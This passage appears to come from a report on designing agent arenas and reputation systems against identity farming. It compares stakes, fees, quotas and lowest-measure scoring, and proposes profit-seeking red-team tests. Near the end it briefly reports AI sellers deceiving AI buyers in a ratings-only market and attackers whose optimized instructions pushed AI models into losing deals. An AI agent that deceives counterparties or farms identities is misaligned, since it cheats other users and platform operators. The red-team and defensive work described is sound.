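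Under the final rules, a blank attacker risks nothing by fighting, because it has no reputation to lose. If it has a 10% chance of beating a fully rated agent, each attempt earns it three cents on average. The arena could base the reward on the lower of the two reputations, so that a blank attacker would win nothing, but newcomers would then have to build a reputation elsewhere before any win paid them. Letting agents decline matches would protect them without putting newcomers at this disadvantage, but strong agents might struggle to find opponents.

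### Defenses that strengthen each other

A burned stake and a reward cap work well together because the designer can use the cap to decide how much to burn. With a 30-cent cap, burning 30 cents is enough. If a promotion doubled the reward while the stake stayed the same, the operator would make 25 cents per victim. A cap without a burned stake limits what each victim earns, but the operator can buy more victims.

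The size of the stake needed also depends on how often cheating is detected. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy run by AI agents, calculates that a stake must be about 3.8 times what an agent could gain by cheating. It assumes that the system catches about 80% of cheats and takes a third of the stake from each one. Under those assumptions, the stake needed to cancel a gain of 25 cents in the arena would be about 94 cents, rising to about $1.89 if detection fell to 40%.

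*AgentCity* also requires each identity to lock up 10% of the job's value, so ten identities would lock up the full value. If the operator gets these stakes back, they add little to the cost of farming.

A quota on rewarded matches can replace a fee, but only if the platform can tell owners apart. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares quotas with fees for academic journals. A quota makes each author choose their best manuscripts. When authors have plenty of manuscripts, a fee that produces the same number of submissions can price some authors out. A quota in an arena would similarly avoid pricing out poorer newcomers, but an operator who could pose as a hundred owners would get a hundred times the allowance.

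### Defenses that leave the same gap

An operator can offset both a registration fee and a waiting period with one sale of the used identity. Suppose the arena charges a 30-cent fee on top of the five-cent creation cost and requires agents to be 90 days old. After a victim has died once, the operator might sell its account for 30 cents to someone who wants an aged account for writing ratings. The operator has then spent five cents on the victim, the same as without either rule. Raising the fee may not help much, because it also raises what buyers will pay for a used account. Selling the account doesn't recover a burned stake.

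Xiong and colleagues describe how the ERC-8004 registry clears an agent's payment address when its owner transfers the identity. The ratings, however, stay with the agent. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes identities that cannot be transferred, to stop owners from selling a reputation to someone who did not earn it, but owners could still sell their private keys.

Even without resale, a one-off cost gets cheaper with use. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, point out that an identity that costs *K* to create and lasts *T* periods costs only *K*/*T* per period. They describe three ways in which defenses fail to charge for every identity in every period:

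- The operator pays once and reuses the result, as with a phone number.
- One resource serves several identities.
- The recurring task is so easy that its cost hardly matters.

Layers that fail in the same way add little protection. A designer can also overestimate a single layer when attackers spread its cost across several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) found that pricing phone verification separately for each account overstated its cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. An assumed cost of 26 cents per identity might therefore really be between 6 and 16 cents.

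Maleki and colleagues instead propose that each identity repeat a short computation every period. The computation uses a random number that nobody knows in advance, has the same deadline for everyone, and cannot be split among processors. In their tests, one processor core could keep one identity active per period, compared with about 80,000 when each identity only had to send a signed message.

An operator with 1,000 aged victims and chips eight times as fast as the slowest honest device would need to run about 125 processors at once. But the computation costs less than a cent per identity per month, so it would add less than three cents to the cost of a 90-day-old victim. Requiring it is therefore more useful against attacks that need many identities at once, such as rigging a vote, than against farming kills one at a time.

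### What the study of combined defenses found

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, from November 2026, tested a combination of defenses on synthetic data. Its design, MagMell, scores authors with ten measures. One counts recognition, such as citations, from trusted authors. Others depend on whether the people who recognise an author are trusted, how often recognition is mutual, and how many of the author's papers nobody uses.

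An attack usually improves some measures and worsens others. A hundred fake citations raise an author's recognition, but they come from identities nobody trusts. Averaging the measures can let the gain outweigh the loss, so MagMell uses the author's lowest measure instead. Most of the measures are *screens*, which lower a score only when an author looks unusual.

The study compared these rules on three attacks. The table shows how many percentile points a newcomer with one strong paper gained or lost:

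| Attack | Lowest measure | Average | Geometric mean | Recognition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 AI-generated papers | +3 | −10 | −22 | +3 |
| 50 AI-generated papers | −61 | −2 | −33 | +18 |
| 20 recognitions from fake identities | −60 | +15 | −26 | +16 |
| 400 recognitions from fake identities | −62 | +42 | −16 | +39 |
| 20 recognitions from a colluding group | −48 | −15 | −38 | +24 |
| 400 recognitions from a colluding group | −62 | −11 | −43 | +39 |

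The average and the lowest measure use the same information, but fake identities raise the newcomer's rank by 42 points under the average and lower it by 62 under the lowest measure. Adding more measures therefore doesn't make a system safe if a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Small attacks still work because the screens have to let through honest authors with a few ignored papers. An operator might spread many small attacks over many accounts.

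The study also proves a limit on what an attacker can gain when the system uses the lowest measure, in a model where each attack has a constant effect and cost. If some mix of attacks raises every measure by more than it costs, the gain keeps growing with effort. Otherwise, the gain can't exceed the gap between the attacker's highest and lowest honest measures. For example, someone whose honest measures range from 40 to 70 could gain at most 30 points. The study does not show which case applies to MagMell.

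Another simulation tested a coalition that made up 5% of authors. Without screens, its members ranked 45 points above honest authors of the same quality. Screens that flagged the most unusual 2% of authors reduced their lead only to 34 points, because a group larger than 2% can mostly escape them. Adding a fixed limit on mutual recognition put the coalition 27 points below honest authors. The limit worked because it applied regardless of how many others behaved the same way.

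This protection had drawbacks for honest authors. Ranking them by their lowest measure had a correlation of 0.51 with their true quality, compared with 0.62 for ranking by the average. About 5% lost at least ten percentile points because of a screen, enough for the system to send them to a human reviewer. In a more varied population, this happened to 9.5% of authors with unusual but legitimate habits and 3.5% of the others. 23% of honest authors would have ranked higher with a new identity, even though new identities started at only about the 27th percentile.

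These results support combining defenses that penalise different parts of an attack, but they don't show that MagMell would make farming unprofitable. Nobody has built it, the rank changes don't include the attackers' costs, and the attackers followed fixed strategies. The study also doesn't conclude that the lowest measure is better than the geometric mean, which ranked honest authors more accurately and lowered the attacker's rank in every attack tested.

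### Paying a team to farm a copy

A designer can test a set of rules by having people or AI agents try to profit from it:

1. **State the largest reward at stake.** This is the most that one operator could take before the platform would notice, including any jobs that a farmed rank could win. If the answer is $1,000, a test with a $10 budget may miss attacks that only pay at scale.
2. **Build a copy of the system.** It needs the live rules, simulated honest players, and current prices for new and used identities.
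3. **Give a team a fixed budget.** The team's only goal is profit, and it may use any method the live system would allow.
4. **Measure the return per dollar.** Divide the outside reward the team collected by the money it spent and did not recover. Above $1, farming is profitable.
5. **Change one rule and repeat.** A new search should follow every change, because an attacker would also look for a new method.

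With $10, a team could buy 200 victims in the original arena and collect $60, a return of $6 per dollar. Under the weighted reward with ten cents burned, a team that bought ratings would get back about $1.96 per dollar. A team that used only blank victims would get nothing and might wrongly report that the arena was safe. Matching the burned stake to the reward lowers the best return to about 85 cents per dollar. The designer should also record the total profit, since a trick that turns $1 into $5 only once does less harm than one that turns $1,000 into $1,500 every day.

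In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) show that searching for profitable attacks can expose weaknesses in AI models. Their attacker bargained with six models over how to split a profit of 40 units. A program varied the attacker's instructions and kept the versions that earned the most. The attacker's average profit rose from 20–22 units to 39–65, depending on the model. A profit above 40 meant the other model had accepted a loss when it could have walked away.

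Wang and colleagues then turned the worst episodes into advice for the models, and all six made a profit against the same attacker. Early results against newly trained attackers were also mostly good, but a minority of cases needed further rounds.

Simulated markets can supply the honest participants in the copy. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed only the rules that enforced honesty in a market of AI buyers and sellers. Sellers exploited a system that relied on ratings alone, but deceived buyers less when they could lose a deposit for making a false claim. The deposit, minus a fee, went to the buyer who challenged the claim, so an operator who controlled both the buyer and the seller would get most of it back. A test for farming therefore has to let one team control several identities, including buyers and sellers.

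A team that finds no working attack may not have searched well enough. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* plans several checks on the search for a larger simulation that has not yet been run. Every set of rules will get the same search budget, and the search must first rediscover attacks already known to work. The researchers will repeat some searches with a much larger budget to see whether the first was too small. They will also re-test the best attacks under fresh conditions, because the top result of many noisy trials is partly luck. Even after these checks, a test shows only the best attack the search found. A limit on daily payouts would reduce the damage from an attack it missed.

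### When to drop the reward

Some systems need to reward defeats. Truebit's verifiers, for example, would have little reason to look for errors without a jackpot. A game doesn't need such a reward if people would fight anyway, as JokerGuy reported was true of most kills that paid EVE bounties. The designer should drop the reward if the extra matches it produces aren't worth the burden that making it safe would put on newcomers.

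The arena should also drop the reward if it cannot distinguish real victims from staged ones and is unwilling to burn as much as it pays. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* similarly proves, in its simplified model, that the only safe weight for a measure in a score is zero if an attacker can raise that measure for free without lowering any other. A kill reward also breaks, by definition, MagMell's rule that no identity may profit from another's loss, which is meant to leave nobody with a reason to cause or stage losses.

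The arena can still display wins without attaching money or access to them. To reward skill, it can pay agents for beating opponents that the arena runs, since an operator can't make those opponents lose on purpose. It would still need to limit prizes per owner, because an operator with one strong agent could enter a hundred copies of it.
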